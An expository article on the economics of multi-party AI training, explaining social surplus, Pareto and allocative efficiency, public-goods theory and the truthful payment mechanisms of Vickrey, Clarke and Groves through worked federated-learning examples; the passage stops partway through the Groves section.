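# Social surplus, Pareto efficiency and allocative efficiency in mechanisms for multi-party AI training

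## What joint training costs and what it is worth

In multi-party AI training, several independent parties produce one machine-learning model. Some bear the cost of supplying data, computing power or labour, others gain from using the finished model, and a party can do both. Economists usually judge such a project by its social surplus, which is the model's total value to its users minus the total cost to its suppliers, both measured in money. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for parties who know things the rule-maker does not, the plan with the largest social surplus is "allocatively efficient". Papers on joint training often call the same plan "Pareto efficient", an older term from welfare economics for an outcome that no feasible change could improve for one party without harming another.

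Unlike Pareto efficiency, allocative efficiency requires a sum across parties, measured in money. Whether the two pick out the same plan depends on what the parties give, what they get and whether they can pay each other.

### Federated learning

Parties usually train jointly because none of them holds enough data alone. Medical records are the classic case. Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that there may be many patients in total, but their records are spread across separate health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation make it hard to collect them in one place.

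Federated learning is a method of training one model on data that stay with their owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). In each round, a central server sends a copy of the current model to a random selection of the participating devices. Each device trains its copy on its own data and sends back the result, called an update, but not the data. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to devices with more examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

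The photos and typed messages used to train the model never leave the phone. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), this reduces privacy risk, but the update the phone sends can still reveal private information. In a simple model based on word counts, the nonzero parts of the update reveal exactly which words the phone's owner typed. McMahan and colleagues expected larger networks to be harder to attack but conceded that attacks are still possible.

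### Suppliers, users and the coordinator

A supplier is any party that contributes something costly to the training. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, list computing, bandwidth, data curation and privacy risk. The largest cost varies by supplier. For phones, McMahan and colleagues thought it was bandwidth, because they assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less and owners who would volunteer only while the phone was charging on unmetered wi-fi. For a bank or a hospital, it may be collecting and cleaning the records. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that firms may also hoard data for fear of creative destruction, in which new firms displace established ones.

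Participants can contribute resources other than data. In crowd computing projects such as Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, volunteers lend spare computing power, and their costs are electricity and hardware.

A user is any party that values the trained model. *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products* (Cong, Weng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of banks that train a joint model to predict credit risk. In this example, the model's value to each bank is the reduction in its bad-debt rate times the principal of its loans. A bank with a billion dollars of loans would value the model at a million dollars if its bad-debt rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point.

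Each of those banks is both a supplier and a user, but the two roles can be separated. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which each party can join the training, buy the finished model or do without it. Buying suits a party with little data or a high cost of taking part, and buyers' payments help reward those who train.

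The coordinator is whoever runs the project, which in federated learning is normally the operator of the server. In the systems that *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) surveys, the server combines the updates, evaluates each party's contribution, and calculates and pays the reward. In economic terms, the coordinator must decide whose contributions go into the model, who may use it, and who pays whom.

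### Why a trained model is non-rival but excludable

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as when someone eats a loaf of bread. A non-rival good, such as a symphony, can be used without leaving less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces this definition to a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson. In 1959 Richard Musgrave added a separate test: a good is excludable if people can be stopped from consuming it. Food is rival and excludable. National defence is neither, which makes it a public good. A film in a cinema is non-rival (up to a point) but excludable, since the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. Economists often call goods like this club goods.

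Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained that rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and law. The owner of a computer program can keep others from using it through encryption or a legal ban on copying. Romer's main example was the design for a new product, which costs a lot to create and almost nothing to copy.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and copying the file costs little compared with training the model. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, therefore compares AI systems to club goods, with access controlled through subscriptions, licences and programming interfaces. The comparison is limited because running a model takes chips, and when computing capacity is congested, one user's queries slow down another's.

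Whoever holds the weights can also choose to give up control over access by publishing them. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Private or Public*, used licence terms, access and prices to score five families of language models on how hard it is to exclude people from them. On a scale from 0 to 1, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each scored 0.30, Llama 0.75 and Qwen 1.00. The scores depend on the choice of proxies, and the models date from 2022 to 2024, but the gap between services that sell access and models with downloadable weights is clear.

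Researchers disagree about whether the joint model in federated learning is an excludable good. Procaccia and colleagues call it a non-excludable public good, because once it exists every party benefits whatever its own effort. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) treats it as excludable, so a party that stays out trains alone and gets nothing from the others' data. Each description fits part of the procedure. The coordinator can easily refuse the model to an outsider, but it is much harder to refuse it to a participant who does little work, because the basic procedure gives participants a copy of the current model to train. A participant can send that copy back unchanged, which Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya call plain free-riding.

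The value of a non-rival good is the sum of its value to everyone who will use it, whereas the value of a loaf of bread is its value to the one person who will eat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two listeners. Neither would pay for it alone, but it is worth building because together they value it at 200.

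### Surplus, payments and private information

A user's valuation is the most money it would give up to have a particular model. A supplier's cost is the least money it would accept for contributing. With these two quantities,

social surplus = sum of users' valuations − sum of contributing suppliers' costs.

Cong and colleagues use this formula for both the banks and crowd computing, and they treat Pareto efficiency and allocative efficiency as two names for the result of maximising it.

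The formula omits payments, but they matter to each party, and the standard way to include them is quasi-linear utility. A user's utility is its valuation minus what it pays, and a supplier's utility is what it receives minus its cost. For a party that is both user and supplier, Alkarmi and colleagues define utility as the benefit from the model, minus the cost of the data contributed, plus the net payment it receives. If every payment one party makes goes to another, the payments cancel when all the utilities are added, and the total equals the social surplus.

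Quasi-linear utility assumes that a unit of money counts the same to every party, rich or poor. This is reasonable for a bank that spends a small part of its budget on a model, but less so for a village clinic that would have to give up a nurse's salary.

A mechanism is a rule that sets contributions and payments based on what the parties report or do. One such rule is an auction in which suppliers bid for the right to contribute data, and another is a fixed fee per thousand examples. The rule has to work even though the parties have private information, which is anything a party knows about its own cost, value or data that the coordinator does not. A server in federated learning usually does not directly know its clients' computing power, data quality or data distribution. In the model of Cong and colleagues, the coordinator also does not initially know the suppliers' costs, how much data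 each can offer, or what the result is worth to each user.

### Three suppliers and two users

In a small example, suppliers A, B and C each hold one dataset, and contributing it costs them 2, 4 and 5 respectively. X and Y want the model but have no data. All figures are in millions of dollars. A party that stays out gains nothing and pays nothing, and without any data there is no model.

| Datasets in the training | Value to X | Value to Y | Total value |
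|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 19 |

Both users prefer more data, but each extra dataset adds less than the one before. The first adds 10 to total value, the second adds 6 and the third adds 3. Models of federated learning generally assume such diminishing returns. In one version of the formula that Alkarmi and colleagues use, the payoff is 1/2 for a model trained on one unit of data, 2/3 for two units and 3/4 for three.

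The coordinator can accept any combination of the three suppliers, which gives eight possible sets.

| Contributing suppliers | Total value | Total cost | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 16 | 6 | **10** |
| A and C | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| B and C | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| A, B and C | 19 | 11 | 8 |

Training on A's and B's datasets together gives the maximum surplus, 10. Adding C's dataset would produce the best available model but lower the surplus to 8, because it adds 3 in value and costs 5. A surplus of 8 is no more than A's dataset achieves alone.

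When A is already in, B's dataset is worth 4 to X and 2 to Y, against a cost of 4. X alone would only break even on it, and Y alone would lose. But the trained model is non-rival, so both can benefit from the same dataset, and their combined value of 6 exceeds the cost. The model is also excludable, but if the coordinator shut Y out after training on A and B, it would save nothing on training, and the surplus would fall from 10 to 3.

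Payments divide the surplus but do not change its total. Suppose user X pays 5 and user Y pays 3, and the coordinator passes 3 to supplier A and 5 to supplier B. X and Y then gain 4 each, and A and B gain 1 each, for a total of 10. If instead X pays 8 and Y pays 6, with 6 going to A and 8 to B, the users gain 1 each and the suppliers 4 each, and the total is still 10.

The example doesn't account for whose data are used, which is important. Procaccia and colleagues trained classifiers on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with a fixed number of examples from two parties. They varied the split and repeated the training 100 times. One party's error on its own kind of data fell steadily as its share of the examples rose. A real user X might therefore care a great deal whether the second dataset came from B or C.

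For a simple linear model, Li and colleagues derive an error with two parts. The part caused by noise in limited data tends to shrink as more parties join, while the part caused by differences between the parties' data grows. When the second effect is larger, a new participant makes the model worse for everyone. The example assumes this cannot happen, because its valuations depend only on the number of datasets and always rise with it.

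Two questions remain even with these simple numbers. The first is whether "maximum surplus" and "Pareto efficient" describe the same plan. The table ranks A and B first by adding X's money to Y's and subtracting A's, but the definition of Pareto efficiency does not require that sum.

The other question is whether a coordinator can reach the surplus of 10 when only A knows A's cost and only X knows X's value. Suppose it asks each supplier for its cost, picks the set that looks best and pays each chosen supplier the cost it reported. If A reports 4 instead of its true cost of 2, the coordinator still picks A and B, and A keeps the extra 2. If A reports 6, B and C appear to be the best pair, and the true surplus drops to 7. Users also have a reason to misreport if their bills depend on what they say the model is worth. If X claims that a second dataset would raise its value only from 5 to 6,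 B's contribution would seem to add 3 at a cost of 4, so the coordinator would stop at A, for a surplus of 8.

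## When Pareto efficiency and maximum surplus are the same goal

Whether a plan is Pareto efficient depends on which changes are feasible, and the most important such change in joint training is a payment. Suppose no one can pay anyone in the three-supplier example. The coordinator chooses which of A, B and C contribute, X and Y both get the model, and each supplier bears its own cost. All eight sets of suppliers are then Pareto efficient, including the empty set, which has a surplus of 0. Any change that adds a supplier makes that supplier worse off, because it bears a cost and gets nothing in return. Any change that only removes suppliers gives X and Y a worse model.

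Once the parties can pay each other, only the set of A and B remains efficient, and it also has the largest surplus. The theory behind this result grew out of a long argument among economists about whether one person's gain can be compared with another's loss.

### From Pareto to the compensation tests

Nineteenth-century utilitarians judged an economy by the sum of everyone's happiness. Vilfredo Pareto rejected this approach. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, he held that utility only represents the order in which a person ranks things, so it can't be added across people. Pareto's criterion doesn't require a sum, but it leaves many outcomes unranked. The economist Knut Wicksell complained that there are infinitely many Pareto-efficient outcomes, and that an outcome can be Pareto-efficient without being satisfactory for society.

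In the 1930s Lionel Robbins concluded that any choice between winners and losers belonged to ethics, not economics. Roy Harrod pointed out that, since almost every policy hurts someone, economists could then no longer defend even the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on grain. The repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners.

*Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes Nicholas Kaldor's 1939 view that an economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating the losers. Kaldor considered it a political question whether the losers, who were landlords in his example, should actually be compensated.

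Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, built a general theory on this idea. He compared different people's satisfactions to readings from thermometers that work on different principles. An economist can combine them only by weighting them, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer equal weights to any others. He therefore called an economy optimal when no "permitted reorganisation" remains, meaning a change that would still show a net advantage after compensating everyone it harms. An economy has indefinitely many such optima, which differ in who holds the wealth.

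HET Website also describes a test that it credits to Hicks. A change passes if the losers could not bribe the winners to give it up.

In the example, moving from B and C to A alone saves B 4 and C 5, while X loses 4, Y loses 2 and A takes on a cost of 2. The gains of 9 exceed the losses of 8, so the winners could compensate the losers and keep 1. The move also passes the bribery test, because the losers would pay at most 8 to prevent it and the winners would want at least 9 to forgo it. But if the winners don't pay compensation, X, Y and A are worse off.

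With several goods, the tests can contradict themselves. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a move can pass Kaldor's test while the move back also passes. In 1974 Robin Boadway found the same problem with adding up money measures of gain. The New Palgrave entry lists some cases where the problem does not arise, including an economy with only one good and a change that leaves relative prices the same. Quasi-linear utility also removes the problem, because each party's gain from a change is then a fixed sum of money. Reversing the change reverses the sign of the total gain, so the two moves cannot both pass. Quasi-linear utility is a reasonable model for three suppliers and two users, but it is less safe for a training project large enough to change the price of chips.

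### The equivalence and its proof

Let v_i(k) be the monetary value of plan k to party i. For a user this is its valuation, for a supplier it is minus its cost, and for a party that is both it is valuation minus cost. Let t_i be the net payment party i receives, which is negative if the party pays. With quasi-linear utility, party i's utility is v_i(k) + t_i. The social surplus W(k) is the sum of all the v_i(k). No money comes in from outside, so the payments t_i sum to zero or less. If the sum is below zero, some of the money paid reaches no party.

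If the parties can make any payments that satisfy this limit, an outcome is Pareto efficient exactly when its plan maximises social surplus and its payments add up to zero.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if its plan k maximises W and its payments add up to zero. The parties' utilities in that outcome add up to W(k). In any other feasible outcome, with plan k′, they add up to at most W(k′), which is no more than W(k). Making someone better off and no one worse off would raise the sum of utilities, so no feasible change can do it.

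For the converse, suppose an outcome fails one of the two conditions. If its payments add up to less than zero, someone can have the missing money at no one's expense, so the outcome is not Pareto efficient. If the payments add up to zero but the plan k does not maximise surplus, some other plan k′ has a surplus that is higher by an amount g. Switch to k′, and change each party's payment to

t_i + v_i(k) − v_i(k′) + g/n,

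where n is the number of parties. The middle terms exactly offset each party's gain or loss from the switch, so every party ends up g/n better off. The new payments still add up to zero, because the middle terms sum to −g and the shares g/n sum to g. The original outcome was therefore not Pareto efficient.

When A contributes alone, the surplus is 8. Switching to A and B raises it by 2, so g is 2 and each of the five parties has a share of 0.4. Under the formula, X pays 3.6 more, Y pays 1.6 more, B receives 4.4, and A and C receive 0.4 each for doing nothing new. X, Y and B, the three parties the change affects, could just as well agree on a simpler deal among themselves.

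| Party | Change in value or cost | Change in money | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +4 | −3 | 1 |
| Y | +2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −4 | +4.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Similar deals improve on the other sets of contributors. If B and C are contributing, A can take C's place and the model is just as good. C saves 5 and pays A 3.5, so each gains 1.5. If all three are contributing, C can withdraw and pay X 2.5 and Y 1.5 to compensate them for the worse model. C then gains 1, and X and Y gain 0.5 each.

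The proof that maximum surplus implies Pareto efficiency assumes only that payments cannot create money. It still holds under any further restriction on who can pay whom, as long as the chosen outcome respects the restriction. The proof of the converse constructs a particular set of payments, so the parties must be free to make them. *Allocation and Distribution* (Bergstrom, 2002), a lecture on public finance, sets the first, easier proof as an exercise and warns students that the converse does not hold in general.

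### The right plan and the missing money

Allocative efficiency concerns only the plan, meaning who contributes and who gets the model. Full Pareto efficiency also requires that no money is wasted. Suppose A and B contribute, X pays 8 and Y pays 6, and the coordinator passes on 5 to A and 7 to B, leaving 2. If the coordinator destroys the 2 or spends it on paperwork that helps no one, the plan is still allocatively efficient, but the outcome is not Pareto efficient, because X and Y could each have had 1 back.

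If the coordinator keeps the 2 and counts as a sixth party, nothing is lost and the outcome is Pareto efficient. Whether leftover money matters therefore depends on whom the definition covers, and papers on federated learning do not always specify this. *A VCG-based fair incentive mechanism for federated learning* (Cong, Yu and colleagues, 2020) has a proposition headed "Pareto efficiency", but the result under that heading is that the payment rule maximises social surplus. On the budget, the paper proves only that payments to suppliers never exceed the coordinator's revenue. The two results together give full Pareto efficiency only if the coordinator counts as a party or returns any leftover money. This matters in practice because payment rules that make honest reporting worthwhile often leave money with the coordinator.

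### Samuelson's condition for a non-rival good

When suppliers can contribute any amount of data, the coordinator needs a rule for how much to take from each. Samuelson's 1954 paper "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" sets out such a rule for public goods. He described the paper as a mathematical exposition of a theory that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had begun some 75 years earlier. Hammond notes in *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's theory, that the paper is two and a half pages long and gives no example of a private or public good.

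Each extra unit of a non-rival good, like the good as a whole, is worth the sum of its values to all its users. On a graph, this means adding the individual demand curves vertically, not horizontally as for a rival good. Bergstrom credits Howard Bowen with drawing this diagram in 1943 and traces a similar one to the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl.

For joint training, let x_i be the amount of data that supplier i contributes, v_j(x) the value of the resulting model to user j, and c_i(x_i) the supplier's cost. When social surplus is at its maximum, a small change in x_i must leave it unchanged, so

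sum over users j of ∂v_j/∂x_i = c_i′(x_i).

The left side is what one more unit of supplier i's data is worth to all users together, and the right side is what that unit costs the supplier. The equation holds for each supplier that contributes some but not all of its data. A supplier that contributes nothing should have a marginal cost at least as high as the users' combined marginal value, and one that contributes all its data should have a marginal cost no higher than that value.

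Take two suppliers with costs x₁² and 3x₂², and let the model's total value to its users be 24√(x₁+x₂). The users' combined marginal value is 12/√(x₁+x₂), and it is the same for both suppliers because only the total amount of data matters. The suppliers' marginal costs are 2x₁ and 6x₂. Setting these equal gives x₁ = 3x₂, so the total is 4x₂ and the marginal value is 6/x₂^½. That has to equal 6x₂, which happens only at x₂ = 1. The optimum is therefore (3, 1), and every margin is 6:

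- marginal value: 12/√4 = 6
- supplier 1's marginal cost: 2 × 3 = 6
- supplier 2's marginal cost: 6 × 1 = 6

The model is worth 24 × 2 = 48, the costs are 9 and 3, and the surplus is 36.

Splitting the work equally would produce the same model at a higher total cost. If each supplier contributed 2 units, the value would still be 48, but the costs would be 4 and 12, leaving a surplus of 32. Supplier 2's last unit of data would cost three times as much as supplier 1's.

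Ignoring a user's value when choosing the amounts also lowers the surplus. Suppose X's share of the value is 16√(x₁+x₂) and Y's is 8√(x₁+x₂). At the optimum, their marginal values are 4 and 2, which add up to 6. If the coordinator chose the amounts that were best for only X and the suppliers, it would take about 3.05 units in total instead of 4. Y would still get the model, but the total surplus would fall to about 34.9.

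Matching margins reliably finds the maximum here because returns diminish and marginal costs rise, so there is only one peak. For cases where that is not so, Hicks listed further requirements, called "total conditions", which rule out gains from dropping an activity entirely or starting one that no one yet pursues. One such case is a model that is useless until it has been trained on a great deal of data. Its margins might match at a small scale even though the best choice is to train on much more data or not to train at all.

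The same logic works with whole datasets, and it is why the best plan in the three-supplier example includes B but not C.

Samuelson was pessimistic about reaching the optimum in practice, because people can hide their true valuations in the hope that others will pay. Even if everyone were honest, the optimum would still be hard to find because, as Samuelson stressed, each person's schedule of marginal values depends on how welfare is divided among the population. If no one's willingness to pay depends on wealth, the marginal values add up to the same total however the money is divided. Otherwise the total can change with the division.

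### When the users run short of cash

The converse fails if the parties cannot make the payments the proof requires. Suppose X and Y hold only 3 in cash between them, A alone contributes, and A receives 2. The surplus is 8, and adding B's dataset would raise it to 10. But B needs at least 4 to break even, X and Y have only 1 left, and A would be worse off if it gave up any of its 2. Replacing A with B would also be unaffordable, because B's 4 exceeds the 3 that X and Y started with. No feasible change helps anyone without harming someone else, so using A alone is Pareto efficient, although its surplus is not the maximum.

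The outcome with A and B, which has the larger surplus, is also still Pareto efficient, by the first half of the proof. But A and B would have only 3 in cash to cover costs of 6, so they would lose 3 between them and at least one would refuse to take part.

Who holds the cash also matters. If X has none and Y has plenty, Y will pay A's cost of 2 to get the first dataset, but it will pay at most 2 for the second, its value to Y. X would gain 4 from the second dataset but cannot contribute. The project therefore stops at A, even though Y could afford every dataset on offer.

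In Bergstrom's example, two people have 3 units of money between them and can spend some of it on a public good. Each person's utility is the money they keep plus the square root of the amount of the good. The sum of utilities is greatest when they spend 1 on the good. But if person 1 owns all the money, person 1 prefers to spend only 1/4, and the result is Pareto efficient. Spending 1 instead would lower person 1's utility by 1/4 and raise person 2's by 1/2, but person 2 has no money to compensate person 1.

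Bergstrom shows that this problem disappears if everyone keeps some money and the amount of the good can vary smoothly. If the amount can only take certain values, having some money is not always enough. Suppose the two people can choose only between 1/4 and 1. If person 2 has 0.1, the smaller amount is still efficient, because person 1 would need 1/4 to accept the larger one. Datasets often come whole, so a user in a joint project may need enough cash for a complete dataset.

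Credit can remove the limit. A bank that expects a better credit-risk model to save it a million dollars can borrow against the saving or promise the suppliers a share of it. This is harder for a hospital whose benefit is healthier patients.

Budgets cause a deeper problem when only the parties know them. *Multi-unit Auctions with Budget Limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) studies auctions of identical items to bidders with limited cash, with Pareto efficiency as the goal instead of maximum surplus. It proves that no deterministic auction always reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome if it must also meet three ordinary requirements: honest bidding is each bidder's best choice whatever the others do, no bidder loses by taking part, and the auctioneer never pays the bidders. When the auctioneer knows the budgets, an ascending auction designed by Lawrence Ausubel is Pareto-efficient and meets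 all three requirements. The theorem does not carry over directly to a trained model, because the auctioned items are rival goods and a model is not. But it shows that switching from maximum surplus to the weaker goal of Pareto efficiency does not guarantee an easier problem.

### Wealth effects

Even a user with plenty of cash may value a model differently as the user gets richer. Suppose Y in the example is a village clinic, and a gift from X raises the amount Y would pay for the third dataset from 1 to 4. C's dataset is then worth 2 to X and 4 to Y, a total of 6, which exceeds its cost of 5. The best plan now uses all three suppliers and has a surplus of 11, although the data, the costs and the training haven't changed. A coordinator would therefore have to know how the money was going to be divided before it could find the efficient plan.

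Bergstrom works through this with two people called Claude and Dorothy, who share a fixed sum W between private spending and a public good Y that costs one unit of money per unit. Claude's utility is his private spending times Y², and Dorothy's is hers times Y, so Claude gives more weight to the public good. The condition that their marginal values add up to the cost comes to

Y = W/2 + (Claude's private spending)/2.

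With W = 60, if Dorothy and Claude have equal private spending, each spends 12 and the efficient amount of the public good is 36. That amount falls towards 30 as Dorothy's share of private spending approaches 100%, and rises towards 40 as Claude's does.

If both people had Dorothy's preferences, the efficient amount would be 30 however they divided the other 30. So quasi-linear utility is not the only case in which efficiency is independent of distribution. Cornes and Bergstrom (1983), in *Independence of Allocative Efficiency from Distribution in the Theory of Public Goods*, identified the whole class. Subject to some regularity conditions, the efficient amount does not depend on distribution if and only if each person's preferences fit the form

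U_i = A(Y)·X_i + B_i(Y),

where X_i is person i's private spending and Y is the public good.

B_i can differ from person to person, so people may value the public good differently, but A must be the same for everyone. More of the public good can make money more useful, but only to the same extent for all. The sum of utilities then depends only on total private spending and on Y, so moving money between people does not affect the best choice of Y. Quasi-linear utility is the special case in which A(Y) is always 1.

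The result applies to outcomes in which everyone keeps some private money. *On strong independence of allocative efficiency from distribution* (Kleinberg, Ma and Weiss, 2012) considers the stronger condition that every redistribution stays efficient, and shows that everyone's utility must then take the same form, A(Y)·X_i, with no individual term. Bergstrom's example of the person with no money illustrates why efficiency isn't guaranteed under every redistribution when people's preferences differ.

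Quasi-linear utility is a poor assumption for public services. If it held, rich towns would choose the same services as poor ones, and Bergstrom says the evidence strongly refutes this. The assumption works better for firms, since a richer bank with the same loans would save the same amount on bad debts. Individuals, schools and charities seem closer to the towns than to firms.

### Whose money counts

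Measuring surplus in money gives more influence to parties with more money. If two clinics would get the same medical benefit from a model, but one has a budget ten times as large and would pay ten times as much, maximising surplus will favour the richer clinic's data and patients. Hicks made a version of this point against Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, who added up money gains without allowing for money mattering more to the poor.

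The same complaint applies to compensation tests when no one pays the compensation. According to the HET Website, Ian Little doubted in 1950 that many people in England would call it an improvement if the rich gained enough to compensate the poor but kept the money and left the poor worse off. Hicks argued that a society that followed the test consistently would benefit nearly everyone in the long run, but Little replied that nothing guarantees today's losers will win later. Little's reply seems at least as strong for a joint training project, which may happen only once.

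The usual defence is that a planner should choose the plan with the largest surplus, then separately use payments to divide the gains fairly. Richard Musgrave proposed a similar split for governments, with one branch responsible for allocation and another for distribution. Hicks also wanted to free efficient reforms "from distributive complications" as far as possible, by pairing each reform with a measure of compensation.

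Suppose the planner in the example counts each unit of money four times when Y has it and once when anyone else does. Without payments, the weighted total is 9 + 28 − 6 = 31 for A and B, and 11 + 32 − 11 = 32 for all three suppliers, so the planner would add C's dataset for Y's sake. But that dataset costs C 5 and is worth only 2 to X and 1 to Y. If C stayed out and paid X 2 and Y 1, both users would be as well off as with the third dataset, and C would save 2. When payments are unrestricted, a planner who wants to favor Y can therefore do so by giving Y money, and never has reason to choose a different set of suppliers.

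The defence works only if someone can make the payments and does. Bergstrom points out that, outside the special class of preferences, the allocation branch cannot do its job without knowing what the distribution branch will do. Hammond describes Julius Margolis's objection that Samuelson had assumed away the heart of the problem by letting an "ethical observer" settle taxes and transfers before the economists began work. Transfers can also cause losses. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, notes that the rule of adding up marginal values assumes taxes that do not distort people's choices. The coordinator of a training project has no power to tax. It can only set the terms on which parties join, and parties who dislike the terms can leave.

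When a planner cannot redistribute money freely, giving more weight to some people's money can change which plan is best. In *Redistribution through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) analysed a market in which buyers and sellers differ in how much they value an object and in how much an extra unit of money is worth to them, neither of which the planner can observe. They assumed that the planner maximises total utility, so money counts for more when it goes to people who need it more, and found that the ordinary market price is not always best. If one side of the market is poorer than the other, the planner does better to charge buyers more than sellers receive and give the difference to the poorer side in equal lump sums. If there is large inequality within one side, controlling the price and rationing the object can be best, even though this prevents some trades that would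 create surplus.

In joint training, the first of these policies would suit a project in which large companies use a model built from poor individuals' data. The companies would pay more per example than the suppliers' prices require, and the extra would go to the suppliers as a group. This would keep some worthwhile data out of the model. The comparison is only an analogy, because the market in that paper is for a rival object, which only one person can own at a time.

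### People outside the project

The surplus includes only the values and costs of suppliers and users. Banks that train a joint credit model count their own savings, but not the losses of borrowers whom the model wrongly turns down. A hospital's cost of contributing records may include its legal risk but not its patients' loss of privacy. Hicks regarded this kind of gap as a serious exception to the case for free markets, because people affect one another's prosperity in many ways without paying or being paid.

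Leaving these people out can change which plan is best. Suppose B's dataset contains personal records, and using them harms the people they describe by 3 in total. Counting that harm, the surplus of A and B falls from 10 to 7. A alone still gives 8, and A and C give 9, which is now the maximum. If the harmed people could join the bargaining, they would gain from paying B to withdraw, and A and C would be the only efficient pair. But they can't, and the five parties who do bargain will find that A and B satisfy every condition in the theorem.

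## Payments that make reports truthful, 1961–1979

A coordinator that has to ask the parties for their costs and values can only maximise the surplus calculated from their reports, which may differ from the true surplus.

If the coordinator in the three-supplier example knows the users' values and reimburses reported costs, A gains by overstating its cost of 2, as long as the coordinator still chooses it. If A reports 4.9 while B and C report honestly, A and B appear to give a surplus of 16 − 4.9 − 4 = 7.1. This still beats the 7 from B and C, so the coordinator picks A and B, and A gains 2.9. If A instead reports 5.5, A and B appear to give only 6.5, so the coordinator picks B and C, and the true surplus falls from 10 to 7.

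A wouldn't report 5.5 if it knew the other costs, because it would lose the sale, but it has to guess them. Suppose it thinks C's cost is 5 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4. Reporting 3.9 would win in both cases and earn 1.9. Reporting 4.9 would earn 2.9 but win only if C's cost is 5, for an average of about 2.2, so A reports 4.9. If C's cost turns out to be 3, the coordinator uses B and C, for a surplus of 9, when A and C would have given 11. Reimbursing costs can therefore waste surplus even when every supplier reports sensibly.

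### Vickrey's second price

The solution came from the study of auctions. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), auctions in which bidders have private information could not be analyzed realistically until William Vickrey and John Harsanyi extended John Nash's game theory. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed that the highest bidder in a sealed-bid auction should win but pay only the second-highest bid.

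For a buyer, the same rule means taking the lowest bid and paying the second-lowest. If the coordinator wanted only one dataset, it would choose A and pay 4, which is B's bid. A's own bid determines whether A sells but has no effect on the price. A therefore gains nothing by bidding anything other than its cost of 2, because a higher bid can only lose it a profitable sale and a lower bid can only win it a sale at a price below its cost. Vickrey added that bidders would save effort because they would no longer have to estimate their rivals' bids.

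Vickrey also considered a public agency that buys and sells a good in any quantity. It asks sellers for their cost curves and pays each seller a separate price for every unit. The price of a seller's tenth unit, for example, is the market price that would have resulted if that seller had supplied only ten units and everyone else had adjusted.

In the previous section's example, where the two suppliers have costs x₁² and 3x₂², the optimum is 3 units from supplier 1 and 1 from supplier 2, and the marginal value and both marginal costs are 6. Without supplier 1, supplier 2 would provide about 1.59 units and the marginal value would be about 9.5. So the agency pays supplier 1 about 9.5 per unit at first, and the price falls to 6 by the end of its third unit. In total, supplier 1 receives about 22.3 and supplier 2 about 6.3.

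Each supplier's report affects how much it sells, but the price it receives for each unit depends only on others' reports. Selling less than it would with a truthful report gives up units priced above their cost, and selling more adds units priced below their cost.

Vickrey disliked that the scheme pays large suppliers more per unit. In this example, supplier 1 averages about 7.4 per unit and supplier 2 averages 6.3. He also disliked that the agency would pay out more than it took in if it used similar prices for buyers. He doubted that the scheme would ever be worth carrying out in full, since raising public money has its own costs.

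### Clarke's charges for users

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, addressed Samuelson's worry that users of a public good would hide their valuations. Clarke's method assigns each user a share of the cost in advance, then adjusts the bill according to how that user's report changed the decision.

Suppose A's dataset is already included, and X and Y must decide whether to add B's for a known cost of 4. B's dataset is worth 4 to X and 2 to Y. The coordinator has assigned 1 of the cost to X and 3 to Y. After paying their shares, X would gain 3 and Y would lose 1. Their combined gain would be 2, so the coordinator buys the dataset.

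X's report changed the decision. If X had been willing to pay only its assigned share of 1, total willingness to pay would have been 1 + 2 = 3, which is below the cost of 4. X therefore pays the part of the cost that Y's value does not cover, which is 4 − 2 = 2. Y's report did not change the decision, so Y pays its assigned share of 3.

X gains nothing by understating its value. Any report of at least 2 leads to the same purchase at the same price. With any lower report, X saves a payment of 2 but loses a dataset worth 4. Y would prefer to stop the purchase, but under Clarke's rule it would then owe 3, the net gain that X would lose. So Y has no reason to lie either.

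The two payments add up to 5, one more than the dataset costs. According to Clarke, the charges always cover the cost, and they match it exactly only if each person's assigned price equals the price the others' reports imply. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states the general principle as charging each individual the cost of their choice to everyone else, or paying them the benefit.

### The Groves payment and its proof

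Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a company whose head office coordinates largely independent divisions. Each manager knows things about their own division that the head office does not, and might lie to influence the head office's decisions. Groves proposed paying each division the profit that the head office expects all the other divisions to make, minus a fixed charge. Each division also keeps its own profit, so its total reward rises and falls with the profit of the whole company.

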